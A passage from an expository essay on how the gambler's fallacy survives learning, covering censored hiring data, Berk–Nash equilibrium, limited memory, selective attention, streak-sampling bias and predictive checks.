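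How much the model needs its fixed belief depends on what the learner knows about the state. If a learner gave independence a small positive probability and was sure that the state never changes, as with a coin, each observation would provide on average about 0.038 nats of evidence for independence, and the odds would shift a thousandfold after some 180 observations. The fixed belief is therefore essential to explaining why the fallacy survives long experience of coins. It matters far less for the mutual fund. An investor who knows only that persistence is at least 0.6 would need thousands of years of returns for a shift that large, and for an investor who allows any turnover, the returns would never favour independence over the best version of the false theory.

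## Learning from data cut short by one's own choices

The investor who followed a mutual fund saw every year's return. Many learners see less because they stop sampling once they have what they want. For example, an employer who hires the first candidate never meets the next one. Statisticians call this censoring. *Mislearning from Censored Data* shows that censoring can turn the gambler's fallacy into a lasting mistake about the quality of what people are sampling. Censoring also makes the fallacy harder to detect.

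### Hiring managers and missing candidates

Kevin He's main example is a series of managers who each fill one job. A manager interviews a candidate early in the hiring season and either hires that person or waits for a second candidate, who comes from a later pool of applicants. The candidates' qualities are independent draws from bell curves. The managers do not know the average quality of either pool, so each one starts from the beliefs of the previous manager and updates them by Bayes' rule. (The results are the same for a single manager who fills a job every year and always does what seems best for that year.)

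All the managers are certain that luck reverses. If the first candidate is one point better than the average of the first pool, they expect the second candidate to be α points worse than the average of the second pool, where α is the reversal parameter.

Managers hire a good first candidate at once, so they meet a second only after a bad first one. If "good" means above average, half of their records contain one good candidate and no second, a quarter contain a bad candidate followed by a good one, and a quarter contain two bad candidates. No record contains two good candidates.

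Managers who expect reversals are not impressed when a good candidate follows a bad one. Two bad candidates in a row surprise them, and they conclude that the second pool must be poor. If they always met both candidates, two good candidates in a row would surprise them just as often and raise their estimate of that pool by as much. Censoring removes the good streaks and leaves the bad ones, so the managers become too pessimistic.

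### A regression line with the wrong slope

The size of this error follows from a regression. Each record that includes two candidates is a point, with the first candidate's quality x on the horizontal axis and the second's quality y on the vertical axis. Because the draws are independent, the points scatter around a flat line. The managers fit a line to these points, but they are certain that it has slope −α, so they can choose only its height.

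Let both pools have a true mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and let α be 0.2. A manager who estimates the mean of the second pool as m expects the second candidate's quality to be m − 0.2x. The best-fitting m minimises the average of

(y − m + 0.2x)²

over the records with a second candidate. It is therefore the average of y + 0.2x in those records. The average of y is 0 whatever rule the managers use for stopping, which leaves

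m = 0.2 × E[x | x ≤ c],

where c is the cutoff above which they hire the first candidate.

With a cutoff of 0, the first candidates whom the managers reject have an average quality of −0.80. The best line has to pass through the middle of the cloud of points, at x = −0.80 and y = 0. From there it slopes down to −0.16 at x = 0, so the managers estimate the second pool's mean as −0.16. With a cutoff of −1, the rejected candidates average −1.53 and the estimate falls to −0.31. For pools with any true means μ₁ and μ₂, the estimate is

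m = μ₂ − α(μ₁ − E[x | x ≤ c]).

An earlier version of *Mislearning from Censored Data* describes the managers' pessimism as "two wrongs making a right". They expect a lucky reversal after a poor first candidate, and they underrate the pool that the second candidate comes from. On average, the two errors cancel and the managers' forecasts are correct for the second candidates they meet.

The managers estimate the first pool correctly because they always see the first candidate. Misjudging that pool's mean would not help them explain the second candidates either, because changing m can raise or lower the line by the same amount without worsening the fit to the first candidates.

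The managers need not be certain of the exact strength of reversals. If they think α lies between 0.1 and 0.3, they settle on 0.1, the slope closest to flat, and their error about the second pool is half as large.

### Why it takes both the bias and the censoring

If α is 0, the formula gives the right answer for every cutoff. Managers who are unsure about α but whose prior includes 0 also get the right answer, because they eventually learn that the line is flat. If managers with α = 0.2 always meet both candidates, the points are centred on x = 0, where their line has the right height despite its wrong slope.

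The direction of the error depends on whether people expect luck to reverse or continue, and on whether they stop after good or bad outcomes. Managers who expected luck to continue, with α = −0.2 and a cutoff of 0, would overestimate the second pool by 0.16. People who believe in reversals but stop after bad outcomes would also overestimate it. For example, an investor who follows an analyst into a second year only after a good first year would expect a worse second year, see an average one, and conclude that second-year analysts are unusually able.

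Censoring can even be useful to a learner with the right model. *Bayesian Sequential Search with Censored Observations* (Lehrer and Li, 2026) studies a person who can always go back to the best offer so far but does not know which of two distributions the offers come from. When the searcher sees every offer exactly, an offer slightly below the current best may be a good sign about the market. The searcher may then want to keep looking after such an offer, which would otherwise be a reason to stop, and no simple cutoff rule is best.

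Suppose instead that the searcher learns only that the new offer was no better. If this happens 80% of the time in a poor market and 50% of the time in a good one, each failure multiplies the odds that the market is poor by 1.6. Such failures always make the searcher more pessimistic. Lehrer and Li show that, under fairly mild conditions, this makes a simple cutoff rule optimal again. Their searcher knows how the censoring works and has no mistaken belief about reversals, so the missing details do not systematically bias the estimates.

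### How censoring hides the error

At the best-fitting m, the managers' forecast for the second candidate is wrong by 0.2 times the distance between x and the average rejected first candidate. For two bell curves with the same variance, the KL divergence is the squared difference between their means divided by twice the variance. The managers' model therefore loses, per record,

P(x ≤ c) × α² × Var(x | x ≤ c) / 2σ²

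nats to the truth, where σ² is the variance of candidates' quality and P(x ≤ c) is the chance of continuing.

| Managers hire the first candidate | Records with a second candidate | Estimated mean of the second pool | Divergence per record (nats) | Records for average evidence of 1,000 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 100% | 0 | 0.0200 | 345 |
| If above 0 | 50% | −0.16 | 0.0036 | 1,900 |
| If above −1 | 16% | −0.31 | 0.0006 | 10,900 |

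The last column compares the truth with the best version of the false belief, for a learner who gives independence a small positive probability. Heavier censoring makes the estimate worse and weakens the evidence against the false belief.

Having fewer second interviews explains only part of the delay. With a cutoff of −1, the managers would need about 1,700 second interviews to accumulate the evidence, compared with 345 when they never stop early. Each interview provides less evidence because the first candidates in these records are all similar, and a sloping line is hard to tell from a flat one over a narrow range of x.

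Managers skip the most informative interviews. After an outstanding first candidate, with x = 2, managers who stop above 0 and have settled on −0.16 would expect the second to average −0.56, when the true average is 0. One such interview would provide about 0.16 nats of evidence against their belief, roughly 20 times as much as the average second interview they do hold. But to hold it, they would have to turn down the outstanding candidate, or at least keep interviewing after the hire.

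With a cutoff of 0, a hundred records include about 50 second candidates. A manager with α = 0.2 would underestimate the second pool after about 87% of such samples, compared with half for a manager without the bias. *Mislearning from Censored Data* also reports that a hundred censored records are enough to produce pessimism with high probability. Even managers who paid attention to everything in their records could therefore have a noticeably wrong estimate for a long time before they had much reason to doubt the belief behind it.

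### The loop between beliefs and stopping

So far the cutoff has been fixed, but managers choose it based on their beliefs. Suppose a manager loses nothing by waiting and a rejected candidate cannot be hired later. The manager should then hire the first candidate if they are better than the second is expected to be. Since both pools have a mean of 0, the best cutoff is 0.

After seeing a first candidate of quality x, the managers expect the second to have quality m − 0.2x. They are indifferent between the two when x = m − 0.2x, so their cutoff is c = m/1.2. If they lower m, their estimate of the second pool, the cutoff falls too. The candidates they still reject are then worse on average, so they expect a larger reversal and are more disappointed when it doesn't come.

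Suppose managers arrive in large cohorts, each cohort learns from the records of the one before, and the original managers use the best cutoff. The next cohort estimates the second pool's mean as −0.160 and lowers the cutoff to −0.133. The cohort after that estimates it as −0.177 and lowers the cutoff to −0.147. The estimate soon settles at about −0.18 and the cutoff at about −0.15, because each new cohort then learns from records that lead it to the same estimate and cutoff as the cohort before.

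If cohorts learn from all earlier records instead, they reach the same point more slowly. Either way, more experience makes each cohort of managers worse at hiring than the last. In this example, the average quality of the person hired falls only slightly, from 0.399 to 0.395, or by about 1%.

If managers instead believed that streaks continue, the feedback would dampen their error rather than amplify it. They would be too optimistic about the second pool and would raise their cutoff. The higher cutoff would bring in more informative records, which would reduce their optimism.

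The managers end up stopping too early even when the first pool is much better than the second, although expecting a reversal can then push them to wait too long. Suppose the true means are 2 and 0, so that the best cutoff is still 0. A manager who knew both means but expected reversals would use a cutoff of 0.33, because a first candidate of quality 0 would seem like bad luck that was about to turn. But by the time the managers' beliefs settle, their estimate of the second pool's mean has fallen to about −0.49 and their cutoff to about −0.07, so they stop slightly too early.

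This happens because the managers' forecasts are right on average across all the first candidates they reject. The better the first candidate, the less they expect from the second, so their forecast must be too low when the first candidate is right at the cutoff for rejection. They base the decision to stop on that forecast.

### Berk–Nash equilibrium

The point at which the managers settle is an example of a Berk–Nash equilibrium, a concept that Esponda and Pouzo (2014), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, introduced for people who act on a misspecified model. It has two conditions:

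- People do what is best given their beliefs.
- They believe only in the best-fitting models in their support, judged on the data that their own behaviour produces.

To measure fit, Esponda and Pouzo calculate the KL divergence for each action and weight it by how often the learner takes that action. Outcomes that would have followed actions never taken therefore get no weight. In Berk's original theorem, the source and the prior determine the best-fitting model, but here it also depends on the learner's choices, which depend on the learner's beliefs.

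The more familiar Nash equilibrium replaces the second condition with correct beliefs. Self-confirming equilibrium lies between the two, because it allows people to be wrong, but only about things they never observe. Someone who wrongly thinks a restaurant is bad, and so never eats there, can be in a self-confirming equilibrium. Everything they observe agrees with their beliefs, though one visit might change their mind.

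The managers, by contrast, already have evidence against their model in their records. After any first candidate they reject, the second averages 0, but their model predicts that average for only one value of x, about −0.90, and is too low or too high for all the others. Every model they consider has the same flaw. Esponda and Pouzo prove that when the models a learner considers include the true one, a Berk–Nash equilibrium is always self-confirming. If the data also single out one prediction for every possible action, it is a Nash equilibrium.

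People's choices can mislead them even when they see every outcome. Esponda and Pouzo analyse an instructor who praises or criticises a student after one performance and then watches another. The performances are independent, but the instructor assumes that the next will equal the last plus some effect of the feedback. If the instructor criticises every below-average performance, those performances average −0.80 and the following ones average 0, so criticism appears to add 0.80. By the same reasoning, praise appears to subtract 0.80. The instructor therefore becomes harsher and ends up criticising some above-average performances. The forced slope is upwards in this case because the instructor expects performance to persist when it actually returns to the mean.

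### Whether beliefs settle at all

Learning could stop at an equilibrium, but it need not reach one. Esponda and Pouzo describe a monopolist choosing between a price of 2, which sells 34 units on average and earns 68, and a price of 10, which sells 2 units and earns 20. The monopolist has ruled out demand that falls this steeply. After charging 2 for a long time, the monopolist fits a demand curve that predicts sales of 10 units at a price of 10, which would earn 100. After charging 10 for a long time, the monopolist thinks that 2 would earn more. The monopolist therefore can't settle on either price, and the only equilibrium mixes them, charging 2 in 35 cases out of 36.

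Esponda and Pouzo prove that every game of the kind they study has at least one Berk–Nash equilibrium. They also prove that, with small random shocks added to the payoffs, if behaviour settles down, it does so at one of these equilibria. They do not show that behaviour must settle regardless of where it starts. *Mislearning from Censored Data* proves this for the hiring problem, provided that managers act one at a time and pass on their beliefs, and that the prior's support includes the unique equilibrium. Both the beliefs and the cutoffs then converge to that equilibrium with probability one.

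The ordinary law of large numbers is not enough to prove this, because each manager's cutoff depends on what earlier managers happened to see. The proof narrows the range of possible beliefs step by step. If the managers are certain that the second pool's mean is between −3 and 3, their cutoffs must lie between −2.5 and 2.5. In the long run, records produced with cutoffs in that range can support only estimates between −0.56 and 0. That restricts the cutoffs further, which restricts the estimates to between about −0.22 and −0.16. The next round restricts them to between −0.184 and −0.177, and repeating the argument leaves a single possible estimate.

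Each step shrinks the range by a factor of at least (1 + α)/α, or six when α is 0.2. The argument works for a belief in reversals of any strength, although a stronger belief can slow convergence. An earlier version of the paper extends the equilibrium and convergence results to many other symmetric distributions and finds the same pessimism with more than two candidates.

### Costs of waiting and what the managers already know

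Anything that makes managers more willing to wait reduces the censoring and therefore the pessimism. If waiting carries a penalty of half a standard deviation of candidate quality, the equilibrium estimate of the second pool is about −0.25. It is −0.18 with no penalty, and −0.12 if managers instead receive a reward of half a standard deviation for waiting. A better chance that managers can go back to the first candidate also reduces the pessimism.

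*Mislearning from Censored Data* suggests that policies such as longer unemployment insurance could partly correct job seekers' beliefs in this way. But a subsidy can improve beliefs without improving decisions, because it also changes decisions directly. In the hiring example, a subsidy of 0.16 standard deviations would bring the cutoff back to 0, even though the managers would still underestimate the second pool by 0.16. A larger subsidy would make them wait too often, unless waiting had benefits they ignored.

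Managers who do not know how much candidates vary make another mistake. They still see more bad streaks than they expect, and they attribute the excess to noise in the second pool. Their estimate of its variance is the true variance plus

α² × Var(x | x ≤ c).

Rabin and Vayanos's investor, who sees all the data, explains the missing reversals by inferring fictitious variation. For the managers, the size of this fictitious variation depends on the stopping rule. With α = 0.2, they overestimate the variance by 4% if they always see both candidates, by 1.5% if they stop after a first candidate above 0, and by 0.8% if they stop after a first candidate above −1.

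This extra noise doesn't change the means estimated from a given set of records, but it can affect the estimates by changing what the managers do. If they might be able to return to the first candidate, a more variable second pool is more attractive, because they can keep a very good draw and may avoid a very bad one. They therefore wait more often, so their records are less censored and their estimate is less pessimistic. Managers who start out knowing the true variance end up more wrong about the mean. As with the investor who knew that fund managers stay, a correct belief makes a misspecified learner's other beliefs less accurate.

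Knowing that both candidates come from the same pool helps more. A manager who is sure of this has to fit one mean to all the candidates, and the first candidates, who are never censored, bring the estimate closer to the truth. With α = 0.2 and a cutoff of 0, the formula in the earlier version of *Mislearning from Censored Data* gives an estimate of −0.056 instead of −0.16. But the manager now underestimates the first candidates too.

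In this case, more censoring does not always make the estimate more pessimistic. With a cutoff of −1 the estimate is −0.047, slightly less pessimistic than with a cutoff of 0, because the misleading second interviews are too rare to affect it much. This version is closer to a coin or a roulette wheel, which people assume stays the same from one trial to the next. For such sources, stopping early does limited harm to estimates of the average, though it still removes evidence about reversals.

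### A different mistake about missing data

Economists have more often studied selection neglect, in which people treat a selected sample as if it were representative. The managers in Kevin He's model avoid this mistake because they know that they see a second candidate only after rejecting the first, and they take the first candidate's quality into account.

Neglecting the selection would help the managers. Because the draws are independent, the second candidates they meet are a fair sample of the second pool, and a manager who averaged these candidates' quality would get the right answer. The managers go wrong by correcting for a reversal that does not exist. In the earlier version of the paper, a group of managers with selection neglect can reduce the society's pessimism, though not remove it.

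Selection neglect does cause errors when what people see depends on something they ignore. Esponda and Pouzo consider a buyer who makes an offer without knowing the seller's asking price or what the item is worth. The buyer always learns the asking price afterwards, but learns the item's value only if the sale goes through. Better items have higher asking prices, but the buyer believes that value and asking price are unrelated.

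For example, let asking prices be spread evenly between 0 and 100, and let every item be worth 30 more to the buyer than the seller asks. The best offer is 30. But suppose the buyer has been offering 20. The sellers who accept have an average asking price of 10, so the items the buyer sees are worth 40 on average. The buyer concludes that all items are worth about 40, and if that were true, the best offer would be 20. The true average is 80, but the buyer never finds out, because low offers attract only cheap items.

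Complete data would not correct this buyer's mistake. If the buyer learned the value of every item, including those not bought, the estimated average would correctly rise to 80. The buyer would then offer 40, still ignoring that a seller who accepts probably has a below-average item, and would earn the same as with an offer of 20. By contrast, complete data would correct the managers' estimate of the second pool, though they would still expect reversals. Kevin He notes that both errors can be seen as mistakes about which things are related, since the buyer overlooks a real connection and the managers imagine one.

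### What job seekers expect

The closest field evidence comes from people looking for work, who stop receiving offers once they accept one. *Job Seekers' Perceptions and Employment Prospects* (Mueller, Spinnewijn and Topa, 2020) uses two American surveys that repeatedly asked unemployed people how likely they were to find a job. One, a national survey, included 948 job seekers between 2012 and 2019. The other followed people receiving unemployment insurance in New Jersey in 2009 and 2010, and 2,384 of them answered the questions about their prospects.

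As a person's unemployment continued, their estimate of their chance of finding a job stayed level or rose slightly. People who are unsure of their prospects should usually become less hopeful after repeated failures. *Mislearning from Censored Data* treats the rise as a sign of the gambler's fallacy, because people may feel that an offer is due after so much bad luck.

The surveys support this reading only in part. Mueller and colleagues find that an individual's true chance of finding a job changes little during unemployment. In the national survey, 12.7% of people who had been out of work for at least seven months found a job each month, compared with 25.8% of the more recently unemployed. In the paper's main model, about 85% of the decline is due to selection, because people with good prospects leave unemployment first, although the margin of error is wide. Expectations rise while the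 true chance stays roughly constant, as we would expect under the fallacy. But the rise is small, and people who simply failed to learn from their rejections would have nearly the same expectations.

The evidence for pessimism is weaker. Kevin He's model predicts that people are too pessimistic at the start of a job search. He points to a figure in the study Mueller and colleagues published in 2021, in which people who have just lost their jobs underestimate their chance of finding work within three months. But in the 2020 draft, Mueller and colleagues describe beliefs at that stage as unbiased in the national survey. Both versions report that job seekers are too optimistic overall, especially the long-term unemployed.

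These findings do not refute the model, because expecting one's own luck to improve could outweigh a low opinion of the job market. But the surveys did not measure these two beliefs separately. They also did not ask what people had inferred from other job seekers' experience, which is how pessimism spreads in the model. Real job seekers differ widely in their prospects, whereas in the model everyone draws from the same pools.

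*Mislearning from Censored Data* proposes a more direct test: check whether subsidizing a longer job search changes what people eventually believe about the quality of the offers available. The subsidy should make them more optimistic if they expect reversals, but have no effect on these beliefs if they have the right model. Researchers could run this test without knowing the true distribution of offers, as long as the subsidy did not change which offers employers made.

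## Learning from summaries, partial memory and selective attention

A learner can watch every flip of a coin and still lose much of the evidence, because it keeps only part of what it saw. People who have seen thousands of coin flips do not remember them in order. At best they remember that about half were heads, which reveals very little about how often the coin switched between heads and tails.

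### What a summary leaves out

A summary never carries more KL divergence than the data it summarises. For any two models, the divergence of the full record splits into two parts:

D(record) = D(summary) + average D(record given the summary).

The second part is the evidence in the details the summary omits. It cannot be negative, and it is zero only if the two models assign the same probabilities to those details once the summary is known.

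For a learner with a one-flip memory, the number of switches is a perfect summary, since the order of the switches is irrelevant. The number of heads is a poor one. A fair coin and a coin with s = 0.6 both land heads half the time, so the two models differ only in how far the count tends to stray from half. In 1,000 flips its standard deviation is 15.8 for the fair coin and 12.9 for the switching coin, whose reversals pull the count back. In a long record, a coin with switch probability s has r = (1 − s)/s times the fair coin's variance. Both counts roughly follow bell curves, and the average evidence against s is

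D = ½(1/r − 1 + ln r).

With s = 0.6, r is two thirds and D is 0.047 nats. The formula does not include the length of the record, because a longer record raises both variances in the same proportion. Someone who keeps only the number of heads from an infinite record has, on average, as much evidence as someone who saw a little over two transitions.

| What the learner keeps from 1,000 flips | Average evidence against s = 0.6 (nats) |
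|---|---|
| Every flip | 20.4 |
| The first flip and the number of switches | 20.4 |
| The number of heads in each of 20 blocks of 50 | 0.9 |
| The total number of heads | 0.047 |

(Longer blocks would raise the third figure slightly, to 0.95 at most.)

If a learner sees only the total number of heads from a fair coin, that total favours the switching coin about 63% of the time. Exactly 500 heads in 1,000 flips, for example, multiplies the odds of the switching coin against the fair one by 1.22, because the switching coin produces balanced totals more often. On average the evidence favours the fair coin, but only because the rarer lopsided totals are stronger evidence. So people who have noticed only that heads and tails come out roughly even have, if anything, seen mild support for the gambler's fallacy.

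### Dorst's learners with limited memory

Dorst uses a memory of this kind to explain why the fallacy persists beyond the roughly 150 outcomes that nearly eliminate it in his learners with full memory. In his "unpacking" model, a learner watches a long sequence, such as 1,000 outcomes, and then remembers only the number of hits in each of several equal blocks. With one block the learner remembers only the overall total, and with 1,000 blocks the whole sequence. Dorst chose this model because people cannot recall particular tosses but seem to remember rough proportions, which experiments suggest they learn well.

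The learners again start with a third of their belief on each of Switchy, Steady and Sticky. With 20 blocks of 50 outcomes, they give a streak of two a 47.2% chance of continuing, on average, and a streak of three a 45.8% chance. Learners with coarser memories, of ten blocks, also write "random" sequences much as people do. At each step, Dorst has them imagine 20 possible outcomes and write down the more common one. They continue a streak 40.6% of the time, compared with 41.5% for Rapoport and Budescu's subjects. After a streak of three, the figures are 32.5% and 29.8%. But the match depends on how many outcomes the learners imagine. With only one, they continue a streak 46.5% of the time.

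On average, complete records from a fair coin count equally against Switchy and Sticky, but block counts count more heavily against Sticky. The variance of a long block's count is 45% of the fair coin's under Dorst's Switchy chain and about 10.6 times the fair coin's under his Sticky chain. By the formula above, each long block provides 0.22 nats of evidence against Switchy and 0.73 against Sticky. Dorst's explanation in terms of divergence therefore works for this kind of memory, although it fails for complete records.

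His averages hide large differences between learners. Both the 47.2% and the 45.8% imply that Switchy's average probability exceeds Sticky's by 17.5 percentage points. But if the block counts follow bell curves, the median learner puts only about 2% on Switchy and gives a streak of three a 49.5% chance of continuing. About one learner in eight thinks Switchy more likely than Steady, and these learners account for most of the average lean towards reversal. Roughly nine in ten think a reversal at least slightly more likely than a continuation. This pattern is fairly similar to the one among Berkeley students in Benjamin and colleagues' study, where the median answer was 50% and a minority pulled the average down.

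### What the result depends on

How far learners lean depends on which chains they consider. Suppose the three hypotheses are one-step chains with switch probabilities of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6. A long block now provides more evidence against the switching chain (0.047 nats) than against the sticking one (0.036 nats), reversing the earlier imbalance. The switching coin tends to produce a narrow range of counts, and a fair coin's counts often fall outside it. The sticking coin's range is wider and includes nearly all of the fair coin's counts. After twenty long blocks, learners on average assign about 30% probability to switching and 29% to sticking, so they hardly lean.

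Dorst argues that any model of limited memory will favour Switchy, because the full distribution of sequences under Steady is closer to Switchy's than to Sticky's. This does not follow, because although the divergence of the full record limits how much evidence a summary can carry against each hypothesis, the summary may discard more of the evidence against one than against the other.

The fallacy also persists only if the number of blocks is fixed. If the learner stores a new count after every 50 flips and never discards one, the evidence keeps growing. Shifting the odds against s = 0.6 a thousandfold would then take about 7,600 flips instead of 338, which is slow but well within a gambler's experience. For the fallacy to survive any amount of data, the learner has to summarize an ever longer history in the same few numbers.

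For the fallacy to survive, a learner who remembers only summary numbers must also fail to count switches. In 1,000 outcomes, Dorst's Switchy chain would produce about 622 switches, with a standard deviation of 13, while a fair coin would produce about 500. A learner who kept a running count of a fair coin's switches would rule out Switchy almost completely, and that count takes no more memory than a count of heads.

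### Why a confident learner does not count switches

People may not count switches because they believe they already know how common switches are. In *Channeled Attention and Stable Errors*, Gagnon-Bartsch, Rabin and Schwartzstein (2023) develop a general theory of errors that survive in this way. An earlier draft with the same title (Gagnon-Bartsch, Rabin and Schwartzstein, 2018) uses the gambler's fallacy to illustrate a familiar objection to models of lasting mistakes, which is that people who commit the fallacy will see more streaks than they expect and so should eventually "get a clue". The reply is that people attend to the information that their own beliefs imply is useful, which often doesn't include the evidence against those beliefs.

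The theory has three main definitions:

- An attentional strategy sorts the possible histories at each date into groups and assigns an action to each group. The learner notices only which group the actual history belongs to.
- A strategy is sufficient if the learner, judging by its prior π, expects to do no worse with it than with any other strategy. It is minimal if no coarser sorting would also be sufficient.
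- Let nₜ be what the learner notices at date t, and let λ be an alternative model, usually the true one. The prior π is attentionally unstable if, with positive probability, the ratio P(nₜ | π)/P(nₜ | λ) has a limit inferior of zero, which means that it keeps coming arbitrarily close to zero. Otherwise π is attentionally stable.

A learner who is certain that s = 0.6 and bets on every flip needs to know only how the last flip landed, so under a minimal strategy it notices nothing else. Its own model and the true one both give "the last flip was heads" a probability of one half, so the likelihood ratio of its model to the true one stays at 1. If the learner noticed every flip, the ratio would shrink towards zero, with its logarithm falling by an average of 0.0204 nats per flip.

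Gagnon-Bartsch and colleagues prove that a stable error remains stable even when the learner has a complete archive of the past, because the learner sees no reason to look up the relevant facts. Dorst's learners, by contrast, would use such an archive at once.

The same inattention can preserve the fallacy in a learner whose prior includes independence. If all bets are at even money, betting on a switch is the best choice when s is 0.6 and no worse than any other when s is 0.5. A learner who gives independence a 1% probability therefore gains nothing by counting switches. If it doesn't count them, it may still give independence a 1% probability after a million flips.

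The two learners differ when the odds are less generous. Suppose a bettor must stake 11 to win 10, so that betting on a switch pays only if switches occur more than 52.4% of the time. The learner that gives independence a 1% probability now has a reason to count switches, since it might be better off not betting. The learner that is certain that s = 0.6 still has no reason to count. It expects to gain 1.6 per bet but loses 0.5 on average, and it may never add up the losses. If it has to watch its balance for some other reason, such as checking that it can cover the next bet, it will see the evidence anyway, because the number of switches determines its winnings. Gagnon-Bartsch and colleagues call this incidental learning. Their example is a bagel seller who has to report cumulative profits for tax and therefore discovers mistakes about demand at the price charged, but not at prices never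 charged.

A harmful error is not necessarily easier to discover than a harmless one. Gagnon-Bartsch and colleagues prove that every misspecified model has some decision problem in which it survives and does harm. Many also have one in which the model is harmless but the learner cannot avoid discovering that it is wrong, such as a problem that pays people to repeat back everything they have seen. Discovery depends more on whether the learner is unsure of something that affects its choices. If a learner allowed values of s between 0.55 and 0.65, and its best bet depended on the exact value, it would have to count switches and would find too few.

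There is some experimental support for this. Gagnon-Bartsch and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Esponda and co-authors in which people made the same kind of prediction many times with full feedback. Participants who were told some of the relevant probabilities in advance were less likely to correct a common mistake than those who had to learn them from the feedback. Other evidence they cite is less direct. Many experienced radiologists failed to notice a gorilla in a lung scan while looking for nodules, but missing a strange object is different from failing to keep track of a frequency. A study of Indonesian seaweed farmers is more relevant, because they seem to have persistently neglected the size of their pods even though data from their own harvests could have shown them that it mattered.

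### Two averages that hide the fallacy

An appendix to an earlier version of *Mislearning from Censored Data* applies the idea to the hiring managers. Their full records contain evidence against their theory, but to decide when to stop interviewing they need only two averages: the average quality x of the first candidates, and the average of y + 0.2x over the records with a second candidate of quality y. (With a finite number of records, they also need to know how many include a second candidate.)

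In the earlier example with a cutoff of 0, these averages settle at 0 and −0.16. A manager who believes that the first pool has a mean of 0 and the second −0.16 expects exactly those averages. Any other pair of averages would also fit some pair of means, so the summary can never be evidence against the belief in reversals.

The managers reach the same estimates and use the same cutoffs whether they keep only the two averages or study every record, because for bell curves with a known slope and variance, the averages contain all the information in the records about the means. The managers discard only the evidence about the slope, which they think they already know. By contrast, Dorst's learners would make better forecasts if they remembered more.

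Attentional stability requires only that the error would go unnoticed under some sufficient strategy, though. A manager who happened to plot second candidates against first ones, perhaps out of curiosity, could still discover it.

### An average that people misread

The summaries so far leave out evidence, but the one studied in *Surprised by the Hot Hand Fallacy?* (Miller and Sanjurjo, 2018) seems to provide positive evidence of reversals. Someone flips a fair coin four times, writes down every flip that comes immediately after a head, and calculates the share of heads among the flips written down. They then repeat this with new sets of four. Most people expect the shares to average one half, but they average 17/42, or about 40%. As the number of sets grows, the average gets closer to 17/42.

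Two of the sixteen possible sequences have no flip that follows a head. The other fourteen are equally likely.

| Flips that follow a head | Number of sequences | Heads among those flips | Average share of heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 1 of 6 | 17% |
| 2 | 6 | 6 of 12 | 50% |
| 3 | 2 | 5 of 6 | 83% |
| All | 14 | 12 of 24 | 40% |

If we pool the flips, exactly half are heads. HHHH contributes three heads to the pool, but in the average across sequences it has the same weight as HTTT, whose single recorded flip is a tail. Heads that follow heads tend to be in sequences with many recorded flips, so each counts for less in the average.

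A person who took the 40% at face value would conclude that s is about 0.6. The bias after a single head is largest with four flips. With 100 flips, the average share of heads after a single head is 49.5%, but after five heads in a row it is still only about 35%. *Supplement to "Surprised by the Hot Hand Fallacy?"* (2018) traces the bias to two sources. One resembles drawing without replacement, because a finite sequence contains a limited number of heads and the streak has used some of them up. The other arises because streaks overlap. Rabin's learner wrongly believes that flips are drawn from an urn without replacement, and averaging over short sequences produces figures that look as if they were.

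*How Experience Confirms the Gambler's Fallacy when Sample Size is Neglected* (Miller and Sanjurjo, 2018) models a person who revises a belief after each sequence using the share of successes among the flips that follow a success. If the person partly ignores how many flips each share is based on, the belief converges to a figure below the true probability. Both this paper and an earlier working paper, *Surprised by the Gambler's and Hot Hand Fallacies?* (2016), report that people who weight the shares correctly lose the fallacy with enough experience, while people who are sufficiently insensitive to sample size never do.

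If s were 0.6, the shares from sets of four flips would average about 32%, not the 40% that a fair coin produces. A Bayesian who knew how the summary worked and saw 40% would therefore become more and more certain that the coin was fair. A learner who misinterprets the average has plenty of evidence to correct the fallacy, unlike someone who keeps only a head count.

Ulrike Hahn and Paul Warren made a related argument in 2009, based on which patterns people see in a short run of flips. Dorst illustrates it with four flips. Across the sixteen possible sequences, HHT and HHH each occur four times, but HHT appears in four sequences and HHH in only three, because HHHH contains HHH twice. Someone who notes only whether a pattern appeared will therefore find HHT more common, and might infer that tails follows two heads 57% of the time. The gap is wider with ten flips, where HHT appears in 77% of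 sequences and HHH in 51%. Farmer, Warren and Hahn, in *Who "Believes" in the Gambler's Fallacy and Why?*, present this as a reason to find the fallacy understandable, given the limits of attention and short-term memory.

### Whether a poor memory excuses the fallacy

Dorst distinguishes two kinds of model. One kind imposes a limit on the mind and derives the best response to it, while the other starts with a mistake. He places his own model in the first group and those of Hahn and Warren and of Rabin in the second. He remarks that nobody has claimed to discover a "fallacy of forgetting". If the learner's prior is reasonable and it has only the block counts, its forecasts are as good as they can be.

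The second condition is harder to defend. A Bayesian doesn't have to remember any flips, because it can update its probabilities after each one and store only the result, which reflects all the evidence so far. Dorst's learners instead forget what they had concluded and start again from the block counts. To defend them, one has to suppose that they were not asking about reversals while they watched. That is plausible for most people, who see coin tosses in passing and first think about streaks when a psychologist asks, but much less plausible for a roulette player who bets on reversals all evening and could notice how often those bets win.

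Inattention is a weaker excuse for the fallacy. Ignoring switches is sensible only for someone who already knows how often they occur, and this learner is wrong about that. Gagnon-Bartsch and colleagues call such attention "subjectively rational" and take the mistaken prior as given. Their theory can explain why the fallacy lasts, but it can justify ignoring switches only by relying on the belief that needs correcting.

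Neglecting sample size is itself a mistake, because the person could have counted the flips. Dorst objects that neither Miller and Sanjurjo nor Hahn and Warren explain why people fail to count. A similar objection applies to his own model, which doesn't explain why people would remember how many heads they saw but not how many switches.

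## How a learner could notice that every model it holds is wrong

Suppose a learner is certain that s = 0.6 and counts the switches in 1,000 transitions of a fair coin. It expects 600 switches, with a standard deviation of 15.5, but sees about 500, more than six standard deviations too few. If s were 0.6, the chance of 500 switches or fewer would be about one in ten billion, yet its posterior doesn't change because the learner was already certain.

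Statisticians call this kind of comparison a predictive check, and it would alert the learner early. The shortfall in switches grows in proportion to the number of transitions, while its standard deviation grows only with the square root of that number, so after about 230 transitions a typical record has so few switches that the model would produce a count that low only once in a thousand tries.

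A learner who is unsure of s can run the check by simulation. It draws a value of s from its posterior, simulates a record with that value, counts the switches, and repeats this many times. For the learner who allows values from 0.55 to 0.7, after 1,000 transitions, the simulated counts centre on 554 with a standard deviation of about 16. The real count of 500 is again far too low, more than three standard deviations below 554.

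The check has to use a feature of the record that carries substantial evidence about reversals. The number of heads carries little, and it would fall inside the 95% range predicted by the learner with s = 0.6 about 89% of the time, however long the record.

### Certain of being calibrated

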